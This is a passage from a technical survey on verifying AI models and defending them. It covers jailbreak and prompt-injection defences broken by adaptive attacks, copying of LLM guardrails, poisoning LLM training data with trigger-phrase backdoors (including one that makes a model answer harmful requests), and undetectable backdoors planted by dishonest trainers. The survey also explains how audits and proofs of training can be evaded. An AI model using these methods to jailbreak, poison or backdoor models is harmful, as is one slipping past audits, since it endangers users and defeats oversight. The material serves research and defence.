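GPT-5 may still be vulnerable with Mem0, despite the 0% success rate. *Trojan Hippo Bench* attributes the drop to Mem0 needing more precisely formatted text, and predicts that optimising the attack against GPT-5 itself would raise the success rate. An attacker could do this without GPT-5's weights, given enough queries.

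Owners can also train a model specifically to resist transfer attacks. *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) describes a defence that kept 62% accuracy under the strongest transfer attack on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, compared with 36% for the best model trained to resist white-box attacks. The defence reduced accuracy on unattacked images by only two percentage points. But it assumes that attackers have to rely on public surrogate models, so the 62% figure no longer applies if the weights leak.

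### Learning from the answers

An attacker who can query the target doesn't need to rely on attacks transferring from another model. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) describes a black-box attack on models that decide credit card applications. It succeeded more than 95% of the time against every classifier tested, from ordinary decision-tree methods to recent neural networks.

A model's answers can also reveal its weights. The small classifier with weights (2, −1) gives the input (0, 0) a score of 0, (1, 0) a score of 2 and (0, 1) a score of −1. Anyone who knows that the classifier is linear can calculate both weights from these three scores. If the provider attached a zero-knowledge proof to each score, the proofs would reveal nothing beyond the scores, but they would not prevent someone from calculating the weights this way.

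The weights of a large network are harder to extract, but attackers can often use a copy that makes similar decisions to develop their attacks. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025) reports such copies of the guardrails, or filters, that decide which requests ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 block. The copy of ChatGPT's guardrail, trained on one type of attack, predicted the guardrail's reactions to another type with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With the two types swapped, it scored 0.88.

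Providers can make a model harder to copy by rounding the scores it returns or adding noise to them. A proof of inference would then have to cover the rounding or noise too, because the returned score is no longer the model's exact output.

### How much do the weights add?

The fairest way to test this is to attack the same model with and without access to its weights. In *SoK*, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested five small language models on 100 harmful requests, using 16 black-box jailbreaks and four that need the weights. The table shows the success rate of the strongest attack of each kind. An attacker with the weights can use all 20, so the last column compares the best of the 20 with the best of the 16.

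| Model | Best black-box attack | Best attack that needs the weights | Gain from having the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 71% | 81% | 10 points |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 85% | 96% | 11 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 98% | 8 points |
| Phi-4 | 80% | 81% | 1 point |
| Qwen3-8B | 97% | 78% | None |

The average gain is six points. These models were easy targets, since two of them answered more than half the requests without any attack. Having the weights might help an attacker more against a model with better defences. The study also did not test retraining, which is probably the most serious thing an attacker can do with the weights.

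Hong and colleagues tested commercial models with only the black-box attacks. The strongest attack succeeded 42% of the time on GPT-5.2 and 94% of the time on GPT-4.1. OpenAI keeps the weights of both models secret, so secrecy can't explain the difference.

Nasr and colleagues studied 12 published defences against jailbreaks and *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model processes for someone else. Most of the original papers reported attack success rates near zero, but their tests used fixed lists of known attacks or weak automated attacks. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and set no tight limit on computation. They used gradients, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search and a competition with more than 500 human participants. Against most of the defences, their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. The developers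 of MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, had reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time.

The attackers did not need gradients to break these defences. One defence, RPO, adds an optimised safety instruction to the prompt. Gradient attacks defeated it 96% of the time, and attacks using reinforcement learning, which learns from feedback on the model's responses, defeated it 98% of the time. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable because a small change of wording can have a large and unpredictable effect. Gradients work much better on image models, so secrecy may protect those models more. *FrameShield* (2025), for instance, reports that a video model trained to resist attacks lost less performance when the attacker had to estimate the gradients from queries.

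MELON, one defence in the study, runs the model a second time with a hidden dummy task and looks for actions that appear in both runs, which suggest an injected instruction. The attack search succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% with full knowledge of it, so secrecy stopped about a fifth of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Because the researchers gave attackers ample computation, the study doesn't show how much a provider gains from limiting queries and closing accounts.

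### Can the weights serve as a key?

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captured its design. Only the key has to stay secret. Zero-knowledge proofs follow this principle, since the proof system can be public. A model owner might claim to follow it too by publishing the architecture and treating the weights as the key.

Model weights work poorly as a secret key. Models trained on similar data often share weaknesses, whereas cryptographers choose keys at random, so one person's key reveals nothing about another's. Every answer from a model also reveals something about its weights, while a good cipher can encrypt any number of messages without exposing its key. An approximate copy of a model is often good enough for an attacker, but a key with one wrong bit is useless. After a leak, the owner can replace a key in moments,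 but a new model is expensive and may have the same weaknesses as the old one.

Weights are also harder to hide. *Gaming security by obscurity* (2011) points out that encrypted data only has to stay secret, while a hidden program also has to run. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) mentions insiders who could leak a model and attackers who could recover one from a device that runs it. An owner should therefore test robustness as if the attacker had the weights, and treat secrecy as an extra layer of protection. Hall and colleagues accept that hiding a well-built system can make its flaws harder to find, but they object to relying on secrecy.

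Secrecy may also change who looks for flaws. Suppose the first person to find a flaw can report it for a $10,000 reward or sell it to criminals for $100,000, and each searcher has a one in five chance of being first. If examining a secret system takes $5,000 worth of work, only dishonest searchers will try, because they can expect $20,000 and honest ones only $2,000. Park and Park (2026) use game theory to generalize this argument in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*. They prove that, with enough searchers, secret systems are more likely than open ones to have their flaws found first by someone who exploits them.

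The proof assumes that some honest searchers can examine open systems at no cost, and that their reports lead to repairs. The second assumption is doubtful for neural networks, and openness helps defenders less when they can't fix the flaws they find. Companies can often patch ordinary software quickly, but nobody knows how to remove all adversarial examples from a large network, and an owner cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

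### What does a proof give away?

A zero-knowledge proof reveals its statement and nothing else, so a model's owner has to consider what an attacker can learn from the statement. A PANDA proof, for example, makes the architecture public, which may help an attacker choose a surrogate. Even the commitment is useful to an attacker, because an unchanged commitment means that the model is unchanged and an attack prepared earlier should still work.

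Exact radii can reveal much more. For a linear classifier with weights w and constant term b, the certified radius at x is the distance to the decision boundary, |w·x + b|/‖w‖, as *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) explains. The small classifier has a radius of 0.894 at (1, 0), 0.447 at (1, 1) and 1.342 at (2, 1). Raising the first coordinate from 1 to 2 adds 0.894 to the radius, and raising the second from 0 to 1 subtracts 0.447. These changes equal the weights, 2 and −1, divided by √5, so an attacker can use three certificates to work out exactly where the boundary is and the shortest way across it.

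A neural network's certificate usually gives less information, because its radius is only a lower bound on the distance to a wrong answer. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Et Tu Certifications*, measured how much such radii help an attacker who uses them to avoid searching where no adversarial example can exist. On small colour photographs, the median change needed to fool the model was 0.83, compared with 0.92 for the best attack that ignored certificates, and the search took a quarter of the time. On ImageNet, the median was 1.14 instead of 2.05, but the attack succeeded on 63% of images instead of 82%. Every successful change was larger than the certified radius, so the attack did not break any certificate.

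The attacker in these experiments also had gradients and could look up the certified radius at every point along the way. An attacker who sees only a few published certificates, and not the weights, has much less information. Cullen and colleagues still recommend keeping certificates confidential, along with the vote shares in randomised smoothing, which let anyone who knows the noise level calculate the radius. An owner who wants to prove robustness publicly cannot fully follow this advice. Proving every certificate at one fixed radius is a reasonable compromise. If customers can choose which radius to test, ten yes-or-no answers are enough to narrow the possible range of an input's certified radius about a thousandfold.

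Missing certificates can help an attacker too. Suppose 20 of 100 inputs are vulnerable within the stated radius, so none of those 20 can have a valid certificate. For the medical text classifier, where CROWN certified 54 of 100 queries, an attacker who picks at random from the uncertified inputs would have a 43% chance of hitting a vulnerable one, up from 20% if they picked from all 100. For the classifier that tells people from robots, with only three certificates, the chance would rise to only 21%. In general, the chance is multiplied by 1/(1 − c), where c is the certified share. The factor reaches 100 when 99% of inputs are certified, so missing certificates help an attacker most when few inputs are vulnerable and nearly all the others are certified.

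An owner can avoid publishing such a list by proving only a total, for example that 5,400 of 10,000 randomly drawn inputs have certificates. The prover would commit to a hidden yes or no for each input, prove that every yes is justified, and reveal only the number of yeses. This saves no computation, because the prover would have to do the same work for inputs without certificates to keep the verifier from identifying them. But the total gives an attacker at most about 13 bits of information, compared with up to 10,000 for the full list.

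Publishing several totals can reveal whether a particular input has a certificate. If the owner proves that 5,400 inputs have certificates, then leaves one input out and proves that 5,399 of the rest do, everyone knows that the missing input had one. The owner should therefore publish few totals and not let anyone choose the inputs.

A hospital also cannot learn anything about its own scan from a total. It needs an individual certificate for that, and the provider cannot be sure that whoever asks for one isn't an attacker. The provider can limit certificates per customer, as it limits queries. An attacker with many accounts could get around both limits, but could then probably learn more from the model's ordinary answers than from its certificates.

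## Does a proof of training rule out poisoned data?

An attacker who can slip text into a model's training data can plant a backdoor without access to the weights or an account with the provider. The trainer collects the text and unknowingly installs the backdoor by training on it. A proof of training remains valid, because the committed weights did come from the committed data. But the trainer can add conditions on the data to the statement it proves.

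### Logs of a training run

The older way to show how a model was trained is to log the training and let someone rerun parts of it. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), the trainer regularly saves the weights and records which data it used for each update. A verifier picks some of the updates, repeats them, and accepts the log if the results are close to the saved weights. The scheme was mainly meant to settle ownership, since someone who steals a finished model does not get its training log. It is secure only if forging a log takes at least as much computation as honest training.

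Two later papers showed that this condition fails. The forger in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) has the finished weights and may modify the dataset. It invents a series of checkpoints that ends at those weights, then alters the training records slightly until each checkpoint seems to lead to the next. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) describes logs that pass even though they contain updates no honest training could produce. Verifiers accept small differences because rounding varies between machines, and they rerun only some of the updates, so a forger can exploit both the tolerance and the unchecked updates.

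*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) assumes that provers cheat only when they gain from it, and includes the prover's identity in the random seed so that a stolen training log is useless to the thief. *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (Chang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports a scheme that withstood the attacks that had broken earlier schemes. Forged logs are also a problem for defenders against poisoning, because a trainer who can forge a log can make it look as if a backdoored model was trained on clean data.

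### Proving every update

A cryptographic proof of training leaves no such room. In its simplest form, each update is

w_{t+1} = w_t − η∇L(w_t; B_t),

where B_t is the batch of records for step t, L is the loss that training tries to reduce, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The trainer proves that B_t came from the committed dataset, that it computed the gradient correctly, and that the next update started from w_{t+1}.

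Proving training is much harder than proving inference because, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains, training is long and often randomised, and each step depends on the one before. The best-known system is Kaizen, from Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024), *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*. It merges each new proof with all the earlier ones, so the verifier receives a single 1.63 MB proof and checks it in 130 milliseconds, however long the training took. The prover needs 15 minutes per update, so at 16 images per batch, one pass over 50,000 images would take about 33 days.

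| System | Parameters | What the prover proves | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL | 10 million | One update on 64 images | Under 1 second |
| Kaizen | 10 million | One update on 16 images, merged with all earlier proofs | 15 minutes |
| VeriLoRA | 13 billion | One update of a small add-on to a fixed model | About 250 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | The finished model's score on a text, with no training steps | 131 seconds for the main operations |

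The networks and machines differ, so the table gives only a rough idea of what is possible. VeriLoRA proves LoRA fine-tuning, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. Proving a thousand updates at its speed would take almost three days. zkLLMPoT avoids proving the training because that would take too much computation for a large language model, so the computation it needs doesn't depend on how long the training took.

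In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argued in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that this overhead comes from how current systems work and can be avoided. Nobody has built the design they propose. The trainer would commit to the dataset, the architecture and the starting weights, then publish hashes of intermediate results at every update. An auditor would pick updates at random, and the trainer would rerun them and prove that samples of the arithmetic match the hashes. The proof would cover the floating-point operations the GPUs actually performed, so there would be no separate integer model. Devices on the network would record the traffic between machines, because otherwise the trainer could publish hashes of a training run that never took place.

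For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, they estimate that this would add 2 to 10% to the cost of training, not counting the proofs themselves. They expect a deployable prototype to take about 36 months and list 13 open problems. One is making reruns match to the last bit. The existing settings that ensure this reduce communication bandwidth by 64 to 89% under a common way of splitting layers across GPUs. The design also does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement learning, both of which matter a great deal for current commercial models.

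As with the sampling of layers, random checks mostly catch trainers who cheat often. If the auditor checks 1% of a million updates, it has a 92% chance of catching a trainer who secretly adds poisoned documents to 250 of them, but only a 1% chance of catching one who alters a single update.

### A valid proof of poisoned training

Suppose a simple training procedure starts with all weights at zero, adds every input labelled "accept" to them, and subtracts every input labelled "reject". Each input has three coordinates, x₁, x₂ and t, and t is zero in all ordinary data.

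| Record | Input | Label | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | (0, 0, 0) |
| 1 | (2, 0, 0) | Accept | (2, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | Reject | (2, −1, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 0, 3) | Reject | (2, −1, −3) |

The first two records produce the small classifier from earlier, and an attacker contributed the last one. The trained model still gives (1, 1, 0) a score of 1 and accepts it, but it gives (1, 1, 1) a score of −2 and rejects it. Every line of the table is correct, so the trainer can prove the whole run. Tests on ordinary data, where t is always zero, will not reveal the backdoor.

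The proof does rule out several other ways to get this model. A trainer who had committed only to records 1 and 2 could not secretly train on record 3 and then prove that the committed data produced the weights (2, −1, −3). A trainer also could not produce a valid proof after counting record 2 twice or changing the last weight by hand. If someone later discovers the backdoor, the trainer can't delete record 3 and deny that it was there, and an investigator with access to the data can work out who supplied it.

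The starting weights matter as much as the data. Training on the two clean records from (0, 0, −3) leads to the same backdoored model. With a neural network, a dishonest trainer could start from backdoored weights, set the learning rate to zero, and produce a valid proof of a million updates on a clean dataset, even though none of them changed the weights. The verifier therefore has to approve the whole procedure, including where the starting weights came from. Their origin is especially important in fine-tuning, which usually starts from someone else's model.

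### How many documents does an attacker need?

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control some percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data. Each poisoned document began like an ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

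The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. It did not work with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

The team found the same pattern with behaviour more dangerous than writing gibberish. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present, and the attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly on the amount of clean data. In a separate test, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened as training continued on clean data. It is still unknown whether 250 documents would be enough to backdoor the much larger commercial models, or whether the backdoor would survive all their later training.

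These numbers make it hard to find the poison by reading a sample. Suppose a dataset of a billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones, and an auditor reads a million documents chosen at random. The chance that the sample contains at least one poisoned document is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^250 ≈ 22%.

Reading the sample at one minute per document would take one person about eight working years. A 95% chance would require reading about 12 million documents, or a century of work.

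The auditor must still recognise the poisoned document. A page that ends in gibberish may not look suspicious, since the web is full of broken pages. An attacker who wants a subtler effect can also write fluent text. But recognising one poisoned document can expose the whole attack, because the trainer can then search the rest of the data for the same trigger. The alternative is to search the trained weights for a backdoor, but some backdoors cannot be found this way.

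### Who decides the order of the data?

A trainer may not need poisoned data to plant a backdoor. Unlike in the addition example, the order of the records affects a neural network, because each update depends on the current weights. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie et al., 2025) mentions that an attacker can plant a backdoor just by reordering clean data. If the trainer may choose the order, it can plant a backdoor this way and still prove that the model was trained on harmless records.

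Deriving the order from a short random seed makes this much harder, but the trainer can still try many seeds and keep the one it likes best. Suppose a bank wants its model to reject one particular applicant, and 1% of seeds produce a model that does. With 300 training runs, the bank has a 95% chance of finding such a seed. That many runs are feasible for a small credit model that trains in minutes, but far too expensive for a large language model.

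The solution, as with randomised smoothing, is to take the seed from a public source after the trainer has committed to the data and the procedure. The rules must also limit the number of attempts. Otherwise, the trainer can commit to 300 slightly different datasets and show the verifier only the result the trainer prefers.

In 2025, Tan and colleagues proposed avoiding the problem for simpler models, such as logistic regression, whose loss has a single lowest point. Their proofs establish *optimum vicinity*, meaning that the final weights are close to that point, and don't cover the steps training took. The choice of seed and data order then hardly matters. These proofs can take little computation. If the slope of the loss grows by at least m for every unit of distance from the lowest point, the weights are at most ‖∇L(w)‖/m away from it, so a single gradient over the whole dataset is enough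 to bound the distance. The method doesn't work for ordinary neural networks, whose loss has many low points, some of them with backdoors. It doesn't help against poisoned data either, because the poison moves the lowest point.

### Adding conditions on the data

The trainer can prove where its data came from as well as which dataset it used. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes proofs tied to a policy that specifies which records the trainer may use and sets quotas for them. The proof can keep the records hidden, and it fails if the trainer swaps in a record that the policy doesn't allow, exceeds a quota or changes the order of the updates.

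Provenance rules help most when the permitted sources are trustworthy, as with a hospital's own records. They help less with text from the open web, where the attacker may be a legitimate source. Percentage quotas are also poorly suited to stopping an attack that needs a fixed number of documents. A limit of 0.1% for unknown websites would admit a million of their documents into a dataset of a billion. An absolute limit of 100 documents per source would be better, since 100 poisoned documents were too few for the attack to work in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, but an attacker with three websites could get around it.

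A trainer could also prove that every record passed a filter. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes how ZkAudit, a system for auditing hidden models, allows this. The provider first proves that the committed weights came from the committed data, and auditors can later ask it to prove the result of any function they choose to run on the weights and data. Because so few documents would be poisoned, the filter would have to check all the data, not just a sample. The filter could be a small language model with 17 million parameters. If proving time scaled with model size, FlashProve's technology could prove the filter's outputs on a billion documents of 1,000 tokens in about 105 days on one H100, a modest expense for a company that trains large models.

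The filter is the weak point. It would probably catch random tokens, but it is a classifier, so attackers can look for poisoned text that it accepts. The trainer has to publish the filter for customers to judge how good it is, and attackers can then test their documents on it before posting them.

Filters are more useful once an auditor knows what to look for, such as a trigger phrase. The auditor can then ask the trainer to prove how many committed documents contain the phrase. For a model without a committed dataset, *zkLLMPoT* offers a weaker check. The auditor sends a suspicious document, and the trainer proves the model's loss on it. An unusually low loss suggests that the model saw the document in training.

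### Defences that tolerate some poison

Some training methods limit what poisoned records can do, so nobody has to find them. One method splits the data into many parts, trains a separate model on each, and answers by majority vote. A fixed hash of each record decides which part it belongs to, so adding a record affects only one model. Suppose the most popular answer gets N_A votes and the runner-up gets N_B. An attacker who adds r records can corrupt at most r models, and each of them can move one vote from the winner to the runner-up. The answer therefore cannot change as long as

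r < (N_A − N_B)/2.

With 1,000 models and a vote of 800 to 150, the answer is safe against up to 324 added records. Nobody has to know which records they are or what they contain. The guarantee is cautious because it assumes that a single record can control a model's vote.

Such guarantees normally require an honest trainer. Jia and colleagues point out that they do not protect a client who outsources training, because the trainer can depart from the method. With a proof of training, the trainer can prove that it split the data correctly and trained each model only on its own part, with a seed that does not depend on the rest of the data. The client then needs proofs of inference for the 1,000 votes, but never has to see the data or the weights. But the limit r applies only to outsiders who contribute data, because a dishonest trainer can poison as many records as it likes before committing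 to them.

Splitting the data lowers the quality of language models too much. The largest model in the poisoning study had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens. Splitting those tokens among 1,000 models leaves 260 million for each, which at the study's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is enough for only 13 million parameters. A vote among 1,000 such models could not replace the original. The method is more realistic for simple classifiers, or for fine-tuning a base model that everybody already trusts.

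Differential privacy is another way to limit the influence of each record. In its simplest form, it guarantees that adding one record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. For 250 records, this limit is e^(250ε). With ε = 1, the limit is too large to give any useful protection against such an attack, and with ε = 0.01 it is still about 12. Zero-knowledge proofs of differentially private training exist, but *zkLLMPoT* reports that they take around 100 hours even for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images.

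### Rerunning the training for a checker who may see the data

Because proving every update takes so much computation, several recent schemes go back to rerunning parts of the training and are designed to avoid the weaknesses of proof-of-learning. They do not hide the data or the weights from the checker.

In Proof-of-Training-Steps (*PoTS*; Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025), an auditor checks single updates during training. The auditor uses the previous weights and the declared batch to recompute the update for only the last layer or last few layers, then compares the result with the trainer's. In a single update, the gradient for these layers depends only on the old weights and the batch, so the auditor can leave the earlier layers frozen and skip most of the computation. The check is up to three times faster than the training step.

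Seddik and colleagues tested this on four language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The trainer claimed to use a clean batch but had poisoned part of it. For most of the models, checking only the last layer revealed the deception when 10% of the batch was poisoned. For Llama-3.2-1B, this check worked only at 50%, unless the auditor included more layers. Secretly adding up to three poisoned updates made the trainer easier to catch.

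The scheme needs identical hardware on both sides. The tests did not go below 10%, but an attacker who spreads out 250 poisoned documents might have only one in a batch of thousands. The design also seems to have a gap, because the auditor compares only the recomputed layers and accepts the trainer's version of the others as the starting point for the next check. A trainer who edits an early layer by hand and updates the last ones honestly should therefore pass.

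Jia and colleagues consider a client who rents computing power and can't check the work alone. Their scheme, RTTD, divides the training into stretches of k updates. One cloud provider performs the whole run, and the client also sends m randomly chosen stretches to other providers, then compares how the returned models behave. A provider who is also training a backdoor into its model should stand out, because honest providers should return similar models. In a test with 16 providers, where half were malicious and each of those used a different backdoor, RTTD identified 99.6% of the malicious ones.

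If tampering with a single update is enough for a backdoor, a client that has m stretches of k updates repeated catches it with probability m·k/T, where T is the total number of updates. With n providers, the repetition adds m·k·(n − 1) updates. In the main experiment, a training run had 45 stretches of 2,000 updates. Repeating nine of them at two other providers would give a 20% chance of detection and add 40% to the computation. Repeating all 45 would triple the computation. The client must also be confident that enough providers are honest and that the dishonest ones aren't working together.

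*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) also uses checkpoints but compares them differently. The client publishes the starting model, the data, the procedure, the seeds and the order of the batches, so the provider chooses none of these. The provider trains the model, saves the weights at regular intervals, and commits to them. After the commitment, a random draw selects which intervals a committee will rerun. For each one, the committee computes the gradient at its own final weights and at the provider's, using the same batch. It examines the whole range of differences between the two gradients, because a single total could hide a large change in a few places. *OVIG* permits differences up to three times the largest that occurred in honest runs on different GPUs.

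The researchers tested OVIG against a provider who knows its rules. At each attacked update, the provider adds as much of a second gradient as the check allows, pushing the model towards a chosen wrong answer. This hardly changes benchmark scores. In one experiment, all ten attacks on an image classifier succeeded, while its accuracy fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%.

On the language model Qwen3-4B, the attack succeeded 86% of the time without any check and never succeeded under OVIG. A simplified version of RTTD still let 64% of the attacks through. Proof-of-learning's distance check worked well on Qwen3-4B when the committee could check every update, but got much worse with longer intervals.

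| Updates between checkpoints | Qwen3-4B, distance check | ResNet-152 (images), distance check | Either model, OVIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| 10 | 5% | 100% | 0% |
| 400 | 31% | 100% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

These success rates apply only to intervals that the committee reruns. With 5% of the intervals audited, five committee members and 2,000 updates between checkpoints, OVIG adds 14.3% to the computation. A provider who tampers with only one interval escapes 95% of the time. OVIG therefore requires a deposit that the provider loses if caught, which is $493 in the paper's example. But if a backdoor is worth $100,000 to the provider, the formula gives a deposit of about $2.1 million, which few providers would agree to for a small fine-tuning job.

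| Method | What the checker must see | Largest language model tested | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-Training-Steps | The declared batch and the weights before and after each checked update | 1.5 billion parameters | Both sides use the same hardware |
| RTTD | All data for the repeated stretches and the weights at both ends | Mostly image classifiers | Enough honest providers, no collusion |
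| OVIG | The published dataset and the weights at both ends of each audited interval | 4 billion parameters, with only a small part trained in most tests | An honest committee majority and a sufficient deposit |
| Cryptographic proof of training | Commitments only | 13 billion parameters, for single fine-tuning updates | A sound proof system |

None of these methods detects poison in the declared data. If the client's own dataset contains 250 poisoned documents, every honest provider in RTTD will train a model with the same backdoor, and the models will match. OVIG's committee will likewise reproduce the backdoored weights and approve them. A client who outsources training can at least search the data for poison, but customers of a company that trains on secret data depend on the conditions the company is willing to prove or on an auditor it lets in.

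## Can someone who has the weights find or remove a planted backdoor?

An auditor who has the weights, the training data and the code may still be unable to find a backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that for some simple networks, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no feasible test will reveal. Papers from 2026 extend this result part of the way towards the networks people use in practice. Outsiders who can only poison the training data have much less power. In some cases, a defender can also remove a backdoor without finding it.

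### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that pays another firm to train a model to decide loan applications. The model is accurate on every test the bank runs. But the firm has kept a secret key, which it uses to sell applicants advice on how to change the last few digits of the loan amount they request so that the model approves them.

Let h be a classifier from the honest training procedure, answering 1 or −1. The dishonest firm runs a different procedure that produces a classifier h̃ and a key. With the key, its holder can turn an input x into a nearby input x′ such that h̃(x′) = −h̃(x). The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test A, the difference

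|Pr[A accepts h] − Pr[A accepts h̃]|

is negligible. This means that as the security parameter n (roughly, the length of the key) grows, the difference shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power. An efficient test is one whose running time grows no faster than some power of n.

The definition has two main versions, which differ in how much access the person looking for the backdoor has, not the attacker. Under *black-box undetectability*, that person can only send inputs to the classifier and read the answers. Under *white-box undetectability*, they get the classifier's complete description, including every weight.

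The black-box result holds for every classifier. It relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The backdoored classifier checks whether one part of the input is a valid signature on the rest. If it is, the classifier gives the answer the trainer wants, and otherwise it gives the original classifier's answer. A tester without the key cannot produce a valid signature, so every query gets the original's answer. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, as almost all cryptography does. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Someone who reads the weights might notice the signature check but still could not find an input that triggers the backdoor.

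White-box undetectability is harder to achieve because the tampering must leave no visible trace in the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues prove it for *random-feature networks*, which have one hidden layer with fixed random weights, so training adjusts only the output layer. If each hidden neuron's weights are plotted as a point, an honest network gives a shapeless cloud. The dishonest trainer draws the points from a distribution in which they gather in thin, evenly spaced layers along one secret direction. Each hidden neuron applies a cosine, and the layers are spaced so that moving the network's input a small step in the secret direction shifts nearly every cosine by half a wave, reversing its sign. The score is a weighted sum of these cosines, so it changes sign too.

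The layers are easy to see along the right direction, but a space with thousands of dimensions has too many directions to try. Telling the patterned cloud from the shapeless one is a problem called continuous learning with errors. An efficient solution would also give an efficient quantum algorithm for certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe that these problems are hard even for quantum computers, and base new encryption methods on that belief. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for networks with one layer of random ReLU neurons. Their proof assumes that it is hard to solve *sparse PCA*, the problem of detecting that random data vary slightly more along one hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates.

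| | Signature backdoor | Random-feature backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Models it applies to | Any | One hidden layer with random, untrained weights |
| Hidden from someone who can only send queries | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden from someone who has the weights | No guarantee | Yes |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Lattice problems or sparse PCA are hard |
| Can someone who has seen triggered inputs make new ones? | No | Yes |

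Defenders have a small advantage in the case shown in the last row. In a random-feature network, the key holder adds the same change to every input, so anyone who obtains one input before and after the change can recover the key by subtracting one from the other.

The dishonest trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the client's own data, so there is no poisoned data for a filter to detect. It deviates from the procedure only in the random numbers it uses. If it is allowed to choose those numbers itself, it can also produce a valid proof of training for the backdoored network.

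Further training on clean data may not remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can rewrite a neural network so that it computes the same function but gradient-based training never changes it. The rewritten network has enough redundancy that changing any single weight doesn't affect the output, so the gradient is zero for every weight. A signature backdoor can therefore survive any amount of fine-tuning. As of 2022, it was not known whether random-feature backdoors could be made to do the same.

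### What becomes of robustness certificates?

Suppose a training algorithm produces only classifiers without adversarial examples. If someone can undetectably backdoor that algorithm, they can produce classifiers that have an adversarial example for every input, yet no efficient test can distinguish them from the robust ones. Goldwasser and colleagues call this a significant roadblock to certifying robustness.

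Certificates such as PANDA's remain sound even when a backdoor is undetectable. A sound certifier never certifies the backdoored classifier at a radius that covers the key holder's changes, because the classifier is not robust at that radius. But no efficient test can reliably distinguish the backdoored classifier from the robust one, and the certifier is an efficient test, so it almost always fails to certify the robust one as well. An honest owner therefore cannot prove that a robust model is robust. A zero-knowledge proof would not help, because the owner has to compute a bound before proving it, and the owner's weights are the same as the auditor's.

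Conversely, if CROWN certifies a network at some input, no key holder can flip the answer there with a change inside the certified radius. The result therefore limits an owner who wants certificates to training methods that make the network's bounds easy to compute, for example by keeping its spectral norms small.

The argument also depends on the honest classifier being robust. Goldwasser and colleagues expected the key holder's changes to be much smaller than those needed for an ordinary adversarial example. But Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report that for the cosine networks, someone without the key can efficiently find better adversarial examples than the key holder's. The honest cosine network is then also fragile, and a certifier is right to refuse both it and the backdoored one.

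### How close the proofs have come to real networks

The 2022 proof covers only one random layer, while deep networks have many trained layers. Researchers have extended the proof to much more general networks using indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program to hide how it works. But this takes too much computation for practical use, and even the networks without a backdoor have to contain scrambled programs.

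Bogdanov and colleagues prove a result for deep networks with ordinary trained layers, under three conditions. The first layer must consist of random numbers that training does not change, and must map n input values to m values, where m is smaller than n. The later layers must not stretch or shrink distances by more than a limited factor. The inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range, as pixel values are. Again, the only difference from honest training is in the first layer's random numbers.

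The key to this backdoor is a change z that the first layer almost cancels out, so x and x + z produce nearly the same output although the inputs are far apart. Unlike the earlier backdoors, this one does not let the key holder flip a decision with a tiny change. But in a system that matches photographs by comparing a network's outputs, two quite different pictures could pass as a match. Distant inputs with nearly the same output exist in the honest network too, because a layer that compresses its input must map some distant inputs close together. Without the key, finding such a pair is as hard as the lattice problems. The key holder's advantage over everyone else grows roughly as 2^(n/m).

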